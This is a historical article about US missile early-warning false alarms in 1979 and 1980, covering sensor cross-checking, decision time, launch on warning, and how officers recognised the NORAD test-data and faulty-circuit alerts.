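# Human decision time as a safeguard against automated false alarms

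## How a missile warning is checked and how much time there is

Early-warning systems alert a government that missiles or aircraft are on their way to attack it. The United States has run ballistic-missile radars since the early 1960s and infrared satellites since the early 1970s, and the Soviet Union built its own network. Both networks have reported attacks that nobody had launched. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection from the non-governmental National Security Archive, traces the American cases back to 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. The staff soon recognised the mistake. Nobody has ever fired a nuclear weapon because of a false warning, which is usually credited in large part to people who had a few minutes to look for more evidence.

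A false alarm is a warning of an attack that does not exist, and a miss is a real attack that people recognise too late or not at all. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated the American system after two false alerts in June 1980, describes this difficulty. The satellites compare the heat of anything bright with the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. A detector that ignored all of them would sooner or later ignore a missile. The Air Force therefore kept the system sensitive and had officers sort the results, which in 1979 meant several routine evaluations a day. Equipment faults added two or three false indications a year, according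 to NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, though nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

Decision time is the interval between the first warning and the last moment at which a response is still possible. Officers mostly use it to seek corroboration, which means checking the warning against evidence from a different source. Two screens that draw on one computer count as a single source. While officers check, they can take reversible steps, such as starting a bomber's engines, which they can undo if the warning proves false. Launching a ballistic missile is irreversible because nobody can call it back.

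### From the satellite to the command posts

In about 1980, a warning of a Soviet missile launch would have begun with a satellite. The United States had three warning satellites, each about 21,000 nautical miles above a fixed point on the equator, according to the Congressional Budget Office study *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981). A large missile's motors burn for four to seven minutes. In a timeline from the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), an infrared satellite detects the plume about one minute after launch. The motors emit hundreds of kilowatts of infrared radiation, so an attacker has practically no way to hide them. Analysts can tell from the number and brightness of the plumes how many missiles were launched, of what type, and roughly from where.

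By 1980, the main job of ground radars was to confirm what the satellites reported, though radars had once supplied the first warning themselves. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, with stations in Greenland, Alaska and England, would detect intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) some minutes into their flight at ranges of up to 3,000 miles. The newer PAVE PAWS radars in Massachusetts and California scanned for submarine-launched missiles (SLBMs). Another radar, in North Dakota, would detect ICBMs near the end of their flight.

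The data went to four command posts: NORAD in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, in Nebraska; the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre inside a mountain at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The routing of this data mattered a good deal in 1980. The satellites and PAVE PAWS fed all four posts directly. Every other sensor fed only NORAD, which analysed the data and sent its results to the other three posts. For a submarine attack, a duty officer in Nebraska could therefore compare two displays, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD. For an ICBM attack, the satellite data still came directly, but the confirming data from the northern radars came only through NORAD.

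### Why two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors relying on different physics should agree before anyone believes an attack is under way. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars detect radio waves reflected off solid objects. Sunlight or a fire may confuse an infrared sensor without affecting a radar, while the moon can return a radar echo but doesn't look like a rocket plume.

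A rough calculation shows how much protection this gives. Before the satellites entered service, a White House analyst expected them to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. If the satellites and the radars each generated one convincing false alarm a year, each lasting ten minutes, and the errors were independent, the two would coincide about once in 26,000 years. They would overlap only if the radar error began within ten minutes before or after the satellite error did, a window of 20 of the 525,600 minutes in a year. A 1970s study by analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, published by the National Security Archive (2019), made the same argument and called the probability "infinitesimal".

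That calculation assumes the errors are unrelated. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress of where to put a new missile, explains why they usually are and how they might not be. Electronic faults tend to be random, and a random fault seldom looks like a plausible attack. People are good at correcting errors, but they can also make highly organised ones that a computer has little ability to correct, such as loading the wrong tape. An error of that sort enters the system after the sensors, so their independence doesn't help unless somebody goes back to the raw data.

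If someone launches a rocket for a test or for research, satellites and radar will both correctly detect it. Dual phenomenology shows whether something is flying, but judging whether it is an attack depends on where it is going, how many others there are, and what the people watching expect.

Confirming a warning also takes time. The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an ICBM's arrival and the northern radars about 15, so an officer who required radar confirmation could spend roughly half the missile's flight waiting for it.

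### The three conferences

When data looked threatening, or merely ambiguous, the four command posts joined a telephone conference. There were three levels.

In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the command posts reviewed the sensor data. Most of these conferences were routine. Each ended when the commander of NORAD judged from the evidence whether there was a threat to North America.

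If he saw a possible threat, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to determine the nature of the threat and order preliminary steps to help forces survive. In practice, that meant moving aircraft, including the airborne command posts from which leaders could direct a war if the ground centres were lost. Hart and Goldwater list four of these conferences for 1979 and the first half of 1980. The General Accounting Office's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five because it also counts 6 June 1980.

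A missile attack conference would have brought in all the senior personnel, including the president. Nobody had ever convened one when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980. Only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons, so the officers on the earlier calls could not have ordered a nuclear strike themselves.

Some reversible steps needed no conference. The commander of SAC had authority to order crews to their bombers and tankers and have them start the engines, and his duty officer could give that order within moments of a warning. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent because a bomber on the ground has only minutes to escape. They pointed out that many further steps, all under senior civilian and military control, were needed before a bomber could fly an attack mission. The two senators also wanted the job of deciding whether an attack was under way to stay separate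 from the job of responding to it, which adds a check between organisations to the one between sensors.

Even reversible precautions can be visible to the other side. In 1980 reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see American aircraft preparing to fly and raise their own alert, which the Americans would then see. One official would give no assurance and said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

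The middle level was used for a real missile in March 1980. Soviet forces launched submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of training. Launches from there were not unusual, but the range of possible impact points for one missile, which operators call a threat fan, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House record published by the National Security Archive, the Pentagon centre convened a threat assessment conference at 21:32, and the president's emergency command aircraft began rolling in the same minute. The call ended five minutes later, because NORAD had placed the impact in Kamchatka, on Soviet soil. The record dates this to 14 March and the Senate report to 15 March, probably because of time zones. NORAD needed to track the missile for a few more minutes to tell where it would land. More sensors would not have helped much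 at 21:32, since there was no error to catch.

### The time budget

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the central United States. Estimates for submarine-launched missiles depend on the submarine's position. Hamre and colleagues gave 15 minutes, and possibly less for coastal targets such as Washington. For a submarine close to shore, the Office of Technology Assessment gave 5 to 10 minutes for targets on the coast and 8 to 15 for the interior. The table follows the Office's scenarios, but takes the first detection from Global Zero. Those scenarios assume a hypothetical future system with more sensors and better communications than the 1980 system had, so the timings in the ICBM column are, if anything, generous for 1980.

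| Minutes after launch | ICBMs aimed at US missile silos | SLBMs from submarines near the US coast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellite detects the plumes | Satellite detects the plumes |
| 5 | Satellite data narrow the targets to the central United States | Earliest warheads reach the coast |
| 10 | Commanders are in contact with the president | Coastal targets hit; some inland targets too |
| 15 | Radars and other sensors predict the impact points | Inland targets hit |
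| 20 | President orders a launch, or decides against it | |
| 30 | Warheads reach the silos | |

Popular accounts usually give the president a much shorter time, three to seven minutes. The figure comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later directed the CIA. Gates was retelling what Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had told him about the night of a false alert in 1979. He wrote it down some sixteen years after the event and does not specify what kind of attack the figure applies to.

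That estimate is still plausible, and the others show how to arrive at it. The American missiles have to be clear of their silos before the warheads arrive. The Office of Technology Assessment allowed a few minutes for this. A 1975 RAND Corporation study estimated that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. By that estimate, the president would have to decide within 23 minutes of the Soviet launch. If the president's advisers wait for the radars at about 15 minutes, eight minutes are left, and some of those will go to finding the president and explaining the situation. The Office estimated that a decision-maker would have 5 to 10 minutes after the impact points became known, and 20 minutes at most.

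These estimates are uncertain. The McDonnell Douglas analysts thought that launch crews and message handling alone would take 15 minutes. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the early 1970s and later a leading critic of the system, replied that they would take three at most. The 12-minute difference in decision time is more than the whole of Brzezinski's range. A 1981 Defense Department report found that one scenario for a submarine attack on the command system left 3.5 minutes. No combination of equipment and procedure could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time.

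### Launch on warning and its deadline

All of this assumes that the president intends to fire before the warheads land. Launch on warning is a posture that allows a country to do so once its sensors report an attack. American officials often used the term interchangeably with "launch under attack", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined as carrying out the war plan after tactical warning and before the first impact. Tactical warning is evidence that missiles have been launched, rather than signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. The alternative to launching on warning is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives.

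Under launch on warning, the president must make an irreversible choice some minutes before the predicted impact, based on evidence from remote sensors. A country that rides out the attack can wait, and it learns that an alarm was false when the predicted time passes and nothing explodes. Its bombers must still take off in time to survive, but they can be recalled. In 1960 the planning staff of the National Security Council thought it essential to avoid launching unrecallable missiles on a false warning, and it counted the possibility of recall as an important advantage of bombers.

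Riding out an attack also involves time pressure. A submarine-launched missile could kill the president before any order went out, which is a reason to decide early under any posture. Waiting might not bring much clarity if the attack were real. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that communications would be so confused afterwards that the sensor data from the first few minutes could remain the best available for a long time. Waiting therefore helps almost entirely in cases where there is no attack.

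Supporters of launch on warning argued that land-based missiles in fixed silos had become easy targets. Harold Brown wrote to the White House in 1970 that Soviet planners would find an attack risky and unattractive if they believed the silos would be empty when their warheads arrived. Brown later became Carter's secretary of defense and supported adding a launch-on-warning option to the war plan. Opponents said that it rushed the president to protect one part of the arsenal when submarines at sea would survive anyway. A 1978 Pentagon study acknowledged that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but concluded that no policy should require it.

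The United States added a launch-under-attack option, using only land-based missiles, to its war plan on 1 October 1979. Two days later, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook an object falling from orbit for a submarine missile, and officers convened a threat assessment conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, wrote that autumn that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missile fields were under attack, and he wanted the option withdrawn. His memorandum went to Brzezinski but apparently no further.

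## 9 November 1979: simulated attack data on live NORAD screens

Five weeks after the false report from Mount Hebo, warning screens in Cheyenne Mountain, at SAC and at the NMCC showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The missiles came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo that month. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wrote the covering note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). He thought the memo added very little to what Brzezinski had already written, but that Carter should see it "if only for the record". The memo gives a timeline of the first few minutes. Brown wrote it within two weeks of the event, but he was the official responsible for the system.

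### Why "the wrong tape" is a simplification

Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had mistakenly loaded an exercise tape into a computer. David Wright repeated this account decades later for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015).

Software that simulated a Soviet attack was running in a test of NORAD's main computer system, 427M, when its output passed into the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. A tape does seem to have been involved, since the State Department told NATO allies that NORAD's system had mistakenly transmitted part of a test tape, but the National Security Archive calls the newspaper version a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure. In March 1980 General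 James Hartinger told the Air Force chief of staff that he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Senator Hart visited NORAD that December and asked why anyone had allowed development testing on the 427M computers. The officers replied that they had foreseen the problem and recommended a separate computer for tests, but their superiors had refused it for lack of funds. The newspaper version instead attributes the false alarm to one person's carelessness.

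The General Accounting Office traced the simulated data to the part of 427M that received warning data, processed it and sent it to the displays. The error spread from there because the system was designed to pass warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

A test scenario is also harder to dismiss than a random fault because it is designed to look like an attack. Brown told Carter that the NORAD operations staff could not immediately tell that the data was false. They began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid, which Brown considered the proper response.

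### The six minutes

In Brown's account, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within sixty seconds that the data included things a real mass attack could not have produced. Inconsistencies began to appear at NORAD after about a minute. The Pentagon's duty officer for operations convened a threat assessment conference, the middle of three levels, and the participants judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm. They saw no need for a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president.

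Two gaps in the evidence stood out:

- The infrared satellites and their data links were working normally, and they showed no launches to match those on NORAD's display.
- The radars were working normally too. They had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display had more than 200 on the way.

Officers could trust the absence of a satellite warning because they knew the sensors were working, and working sensors could hardly miss the plumes of hundreds of missiles. SAC and the Pentagon could also check the satellite data without asking NORAD, since the satellites fed all four command posts directly. Brown gave these direct links much of the credit. If every post had depended on NORAD's computers, all four would have seen the same false attack.

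A missile from a submarine close to shore could reach a coastal target in five to ten minutes, so a conference that took six minutes to begin doubting the display might have finished about when the first warheads were due. In Brown's timeline, the doubts began five minutes earlier.

How the alert ended is less clear than how it began. According to the headline of a set of documents that the National Security Archive published in 2020, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway". Taken literally, this means NORAD came to believe in the attack two minutes after the Pentagon's conference had dismissed it. That contradicts Brown and the NORAD officers who told Hart that almost from the outset they had seen a "very high probability" that the warning was false. The simplest explanation would be that the headline is missing a "no". Even then, the Archive's and Brown's timings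 would differ by two minutes, possibly because NORAD gave its formal verdict after the conference had reached its own.

Wright thinks that officers were sceptical from the start because tension with Moscow was low, and that being able to ask the radar sites what they saw also helped. If communications had been down, or the radars had been tracking an unrelated launch, the same display would have been much harder to dismiss. His point about tension is weaker than his point about communications, because relations with the Soviet Union had already worsened during the previous year.

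### What officers did before dismissing the alarm

NORAD put its interceptors on alert, and ten fighters took off. These aircraft were meant to intercept bombers and could not have stopped ballistic missiles. The president's emergency command aircraft, a converted Boeing 747, took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the secretary of defense.

Brown counted both launches among the problems to correct and ordered a review of the procedures behind them. The State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had flown because of an earlier alert, but Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the incident, found that no such alert had occurred.

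Accounts disagree more seriously about the nuclear forces. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any American nuclear force. Later accounts describe a larger response. According to Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Wright wrote that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that underground Minuteman launch centres received a preliminary warning that a massive attack was under way.

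The PBS account and Brown's can both be true, because his sentence covers only orders and aircraft, and a launch crew can receive a warning message without being ordered to a higher state of readiness. The claim about bomber crews does contradict him. SAC crews did go to their bombers and start the engines in June 1980, and writers who treat the alerts together may have misdated that detail to November 1979. The National Security Archive's description of the defensive actions on 9 November lists the fighters and the command aircraft but no bombers.

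Brown had reasons to describe the night mildly, and one answer he suggested for Congress and the press went too far. He proposed saying that the incident had stayed entirely within the command and control community, although ten fighter pilots were in the air because of it. But his statement to the president about the bombers was specific and other officials could check it, and the later accounts do not name an order or a base that would refute it.

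### The 3 a.m. call

According to Robert Gates's memoir, Odom woke Brzezinski with a telephone call at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski wanted confirmation of the launch and the targets before he called the president, and he told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles, an all-out attack. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

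The passage, as the National Security Archive reprinted it in 2012, contains no date. Only its last sentence, in which Gates blamed exercise tapes, ties it to 9 November. The Archive therefore placed the call in the middle of that night, and some journalists have since dated the whole alert to the same hours. In UPI's anniversary story (2019), analysts see the missiles on their monitors at 3 a.m. But Pentagon officials said the alert came in the "morning", according to a press report from the time summarised in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). "Morning" would be a slightly odd word for the small hours.

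Those officials also said the alert had not seemed urgent enough to notify top government or military leaders. In 2012 the Archive considered this misleading, because it believed Brzezinski had received the call. If the call came on another night, the officials may have been right. Brown's timeline also supports this, because by the time Odom could have made a second call to report an all-out attack, officers at SAC and the Pentagon would already have doubted the display for several minutes.

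The first of two other candidates is 3 October 1979, the night of the Mount Hebo report, when the Pentagon woke Odom at 4 a.m. He described the call to Brzezinski the same day in a memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). The SIOP was the American nuclear war plan. Odom called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer should, technically, have started a more urgent conference that would have included Brzezinski and Brown. He held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom told Brzezinski that he could have put him and the president on the line instantly, but that they would have had only uncertain data, on which nobody could have based a confident decision.

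The other candidate is 3 June 1980, when a faulty circuit produced a false attack warning at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written three days later, also places that conference call in the early morning. Odom listened to the call, and the headline of the Archive's 2020 collection quotes him as saying "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

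| | When | Missiles reported | Odom's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's story | 3 a.m. | About 250, then 2,200 | Calls Brzezinski three times |
| 3 October 1979 | 4 a.m. | One, from a submarine | Joins the conference, then writes to Brzezinski |
| 9 November 1979 | "Morning" | 1,400 in all; Brown gave over 200 from submarines | Forwards Brown's memo |
| 3 June 1980 | About 2:26 a.m. | 2, then 200 from submarines; ICBMs later | Monitors the conference |

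June 1980 best fits the hour of the call and Odom's presence. The larger number, 2,200, also hints at June, because the faulty circuit put 2s in place of zeros in the missile counts. It is only a hint, since the Archive describes three-digit counts and the fault could not have produced 250. Daryl Kimball, who directed the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, dated the call to 3 June 1980 in a magazine article (Kimball 2019). In the version IPS carried, however, the same story follows directly from the 9 November alert.

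Odom's notes also cast doubt on the story of the night-time calls, whatever its date. He usually listened to the conference himself and reported to Brzezinski in writing afterwards. He did so in October 1979 and again after the Soviet training launches of March 1980 (Odom 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). If he had phoned Brzezinski three times in the night, he would hardly have needed to tell him the next day that he had monitored the conference, assuming Brzezinski was the person he was telling.

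Brzezinski may well have received a frightening call, and if so it probably came in June 1980. Gates or Brzezinski could easily have mistakenly linked that call to the more famous cause. The claim that Brzezinski was a minute away from waking the president is much less well supported, because it comes from the memoir and neither Brown's memo nor Odom's notes of the calls back it up.

### Brezhnev's message

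On 14 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message for Carter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev had seen reports that American systems had mistakenly signalled a nuclear attack and that the United States had put forces on alert. He called this "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was most worried by the report that nobody had told Carter or his secretary of defense. That report seems to have been correct, at least while the alert lasted. When Hart asked the NORAD officers in December why neither man had been told, they said the warning had looked false almost from the start.

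American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's message was sincere. Odom called it "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" in his memo to Brzezinski, *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*. NATO was due to decide the following month on new long-range nuclear missiles in Europe, and Odom expected the Soviet Union to use the incident to bring anti-nuclear groups into the streets. He wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no reason to send another protest, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin beside that argument.

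In a memo that the National Security Archive has published, Shulman wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He doubted that Moscow had hidden political purposes. He asked whether Americans wouldn't be concerned if they learned that a similar false alert in the Soviet Union had sent a dozen planes into the air.

The sharp version was used, partly because Vance approved it by accident. On 4 December a State Department official told the Soviet embassy that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control. Moscow replied on 19 December that it had not wanted a polemic and had acted from a "profound and natural concern".

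Brezhnev complained five days after the alert, and his message refers to reports, so this was not a case of Soviet officers seeing American aircraft take off and raising their own alert. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed anything on the day. The exchange shows that a foreign government may not regard such precautions as merely defensive. The command aircraft is the clearest example, because a president who was about to start a nuclear war would also want it in the air. The Americans knew why it had taken off, but Moscow had only newspaper reports and, nearly three weeks later, an angry reply.

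### Keeping test data off the live system

Brown found the incident reassuring about the system as a whole, while admitting that NORAD's computers still had bugs. He told Carter that he had made a recurrence impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned.

Test data entered the live system twice more within four months, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) shows. On 5 March 1980, staff were running simulations at a new West Coast PAVE PAWS radar that was not yet in service. The radar's computer classified one simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD. The next day, during a test of the 427M system, staff at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real.

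No forces reacted on either day. For the second test, the organisers had notified all users 72 hours ahead, turned on warning lights at NORAD and opened a voice line to every participant. A NORAD general was supervising. Everyone recognised the error at once, but officers still convened a missile display conference, the lowest level of conference, and NORAD formally reported its assessment.

Although test data had still got in, Brown's rule had therefore prevented a false alarm by ensuring that people expected it. This carries a risk, because officers who know that a test is running could mistake a real missile on their screens for part of it. Eight days after the second error, Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November incident.

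The more thorough remedy was a separate test facility, which NORAD had asked for before the alert. By May 1981 the Air Force had built one in Colorado Springs, where programmers could develop and test all the warning software away from Cheyenne Mountain. The General Accounting Office classed the 9 November error as preventable and judged that the new facility should prevent others like it.

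## May and June 1980: a faulty circuit reports incoming missiles

On 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980, a fault in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts caused displays there to show Soviet missiles. A separate test facility could keep simulated attacks out of the live warning system, but it would not have prevented these false alarms, which did not come from tests. Defense Secretary Brown described all three incidents to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum dated 7 June. He wrote that they further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". Newspapers reported the June alerts within weeks, but the May incident was not publicly known until the National Security Archive published Brown's memorandum in 2012.

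### A line test in the form of an attack warning

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. As Hart and Goldwater explain, these messages had the same format as a real warning, with spaces for the numbers of submarine-launched missiles and ICBMs. When there was no attack, every space held zeros.

A minicomputer called a multiplexer put NORAD's data into this form for transmission. In late May one of its integrated circuits, a 46-cent part, began replacing zeros with 2s at random, so different command posts received different wrong numbers at different times.

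If any digit in a field of four zeros can turn into a 2, the field can show 16 values between 0 and 2,222. Most of the counts on the three dates are among them: 2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020. The exceptions are the 9,000 missiles shown at the alternate command centre at Fort Ritchie on 28 May and the 6 shown at the Pentagon on 6 June. The official accounts explain neither. The computer scientist Alan Borning wrote that the chip filled the spaces with random digits (Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*). Random digits could include a 9 or a 6, but would hardly have produced so many 2s. The circuit probably turned zeros into 2s most of the time and occasionally failed in another way.

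NORAD's own screens never showed the false missiles, because their data bypassed the multiplexer. The officers in Cheyenne Mountain had no display of what they were sending to everyone else, so when SAC asked about incoming missiles, they could only answer that they saw none. In November 1979, the false data had entered further upstream, and NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon had all seen an attack.

According to Borning, the messages had none of the standard protections against transmission errors. In the usual method, the sender calculates a few extra digits from the contents of a message and sends them with it. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, something has changed on the way. This check could have exposed the false 2s if NORAD's main computer had calculated the extra digits before the message reached the multiplexer.

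### From the first display to the end of the alert

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and Fort Ritchie's showed 9,000 for about as long. The numbers vanished before anyone acted. NORAD began a technical investigation but had not found the fault when it recurred six days later.

The alert of 3 June lasted about half an hour. The table counts minutes from the first false attack display at SAC, which Hart and Goldwater put at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. Most of the times come from Brown's memorandum and from *3/6 June False Indications*, a chronology that Captain Victor Budura of NORAD's operations staff prepared in July (Budura, 1980). The entry for minutes 2 to 6 is based on the Senate report.

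| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 before | The Pentagon display briefly shows missiles classed as no threat |
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2 to 6 | SAC's display clears; SAC tells crews to stop engines but stay aboard; NORAD reports all systems clear |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
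| 12 | The Pentagon display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference; its display then shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have already landed |
| About 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon convenes a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| About 29 | NORAD formally reports "no" attack |
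| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD denied the attack four times, first by telephone, when SAC called about its display and NORAD's staff replied that they had no sign of any launch. Hart and Goldwater mention this call before the engine order, so SAC's duty controller may already have heard the denial when he alerted the crews. He had little choice, because his instructions were to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of an attack, and a display showing 200 missiles counted as one even though NORAD had no sign of a launch.

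About a hundred B-52 crews received the order, by Borning's count. No SAC aircraft taxied or took off. At Andrews Air Force Base, the president's command aircraft taxied into position for an emergency launch, but officers kept it on the ground. The Pacific Command's aircraft, based in Hawaii, took off and stayed in the air for several hours. Brown attributed the takeoff to the threat conference, which automatically triggered such precautions.

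It is hard to understand why the Pentagon's duty officer convened that conference. Hart and Goldwater write that all the command posts were already convinced the data were wrong, and that he used the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The decision sounds less deliberate in Brown's account, in which the officer raised the level of the call after his display had shown 220 ICBMs, and asked NORAD for an assessment. NORAD had already given an assessment nine minutes earlier. Budura's chronology also appears to put the last false indications at minute 18, six minutes before the conference opened. The Pacific Command launched an aircraft because of the conference, which, if the two senators are right, was held to confirm that there was no threat.

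Kimball dates the 3 a.m. call to Zbigniew Brzezinski to this night, and the hour fits well with the threat conference, which ran from about 2:50 to 2:58 a.m. in Washington. A display that could show 2,020 missiles could also have shown the 2,200 in the story, although no record mentions that figure. But by 2:50 NORAD had been telling the other posts for more than twenty minutes that it saw no missiles. If the conference prompted the call, the officers on duty had already stopped believing the alarm that frightened Brzezinski.

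### How officers recognised the error

Hart and Goldwater's interviews with Air Force personnel produced three reasons for disbelieving the displays:

- No satellite or radar had detected a missile.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- The command posts were receiving significantly different numbers.

The duty officers could see at once that sensor data were missing, because the data would have appeared on the same boards as the computer's messages. Brown thought the officers had therefore known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. The check against sensor data was strongest for the first display at SAC, because the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars both fed SAC directly. It was weaker for the 2,020 ICBMs, which SAC's display attributed to the northern radars, because the satellites were SAC's only source independent of NORAD for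 those missiles.

It took longer to see that the sequence was illogical. A jump from 2 missiles to 200 in eighteen seconds could still have been the start of a large attack, but the missiles then disappeared from SAC's display. The clearest absurdity came about a quarter of an hour into the alert, when the Pentagon's display showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed. An ICBM's flight takes half an hour, so these would have been launched well before the first display appeared, and they would have struck without anyone noticing.

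The third clue was that the displays disagreed, which officers could discover only by talking to each other. For the first twelve minutes, the Pentagon display showed no threat while SAC was preparing a hundred bombers to escape an attack. Anyone who compared the Pentagon and SAC displays would have known that at least one was wrong. The command posts did not all join a conference until minute 14, although SAC and NORAD had spoken earlier.

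### Where the accounts of 3 June disagree

The sources disagree most about how long the alert lasted. Borning writes that officers cancelled it after three minutes and 12 seconds, while Brown's memorandum and Budura's chronology give 32 or 33 minutes. Borning names the Senate report as his main source, but it contains no such figure. Brown (1980) wrote in *False Missile Alerts*, a second memorandum to Carter dated 13 June, that the appropriate people in the command centres had recognised the false indications within two to three minutes. Borning's figure may refer to that moment rather than to the end of the alert, which came about thirty minutes later.

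Borning also places SAC's order to start engines after the Pentagon display had shown missiles, while Brown and Budura place it about ten minutes before. Their accounts deserve more trust because both had access to NORAD's and SAC's records, and Brown wrote four days after the event.

Hart and Goldwater say that the Pacific aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, but in Budura's chronology it took off three minutes before the formal confirmation. The order hardly matters, because NORAD had assessed the display as false about eleven minutes before take-off.

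How the other nuclear forces responded is less certain. The *New York Times* reported on 18 June that Minuteman crews had gone to a higher state of alert and that the Navy had informed submarine crews. Neither claim appears in Brown's account or Budura's. Both men left out other things, and Budura does not mention the president's command aircraft, so their omission of these claims is only weak evidence against the newspaper's report.

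### 6 June: the same fault again

After 3 June NORAD added software that should have recognised the error if it happened again. It also ran its computers in the same configuration as before, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the software failed to detect it. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. Within seconds the Pentagon's display showed 6 missiles and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020.

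SAC sounded the alarm two minutes later, and its crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that SAC had responded "as a result" of the software's failure to identify the error. If officers expect an automatic check to flag a known fault, a display without a flag looks more like a real attack.

The rest of the response was much quicker than on 3 June. The Pentagon opened a missile display conference at minute 2 instead of minute 14. NORAD stated at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the conference closed at minute 4. According to a memorandum White House staff wrote that day, nobody convened a threat assessment conference, so the General Accounting Office was probably wrong to list one for that date. The president's command aircraft did not move. False numbers kept arriving until minute 14 while staff searched for the cause, and SAC ended its alert at minute 17.

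One likely reason for the improvement is that SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon had kept a voice line open since the first June alert, so they could compare displays without first arranging a call. This saved the most time at the Pentagon. It did not affect SAC's engine order, because the duty officer's instructions did not require him to compare anything.

### What NORAD and SAC changed

The Pentagon announced the cause on 17 June. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer circuit fingered as cause of missile alert* (1980) reported that officials had pinpointed a faulty circuit the size of a small coin. Three days before the announcement, however, a report to Brown had called the circuit the most likely cause, but not a certain one. Specialists at Texas Instruments, Ford Aerospace and two laboratories examined silver tarnish on the circuit's pins and ruled out the tarnish as a factor. In July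 Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

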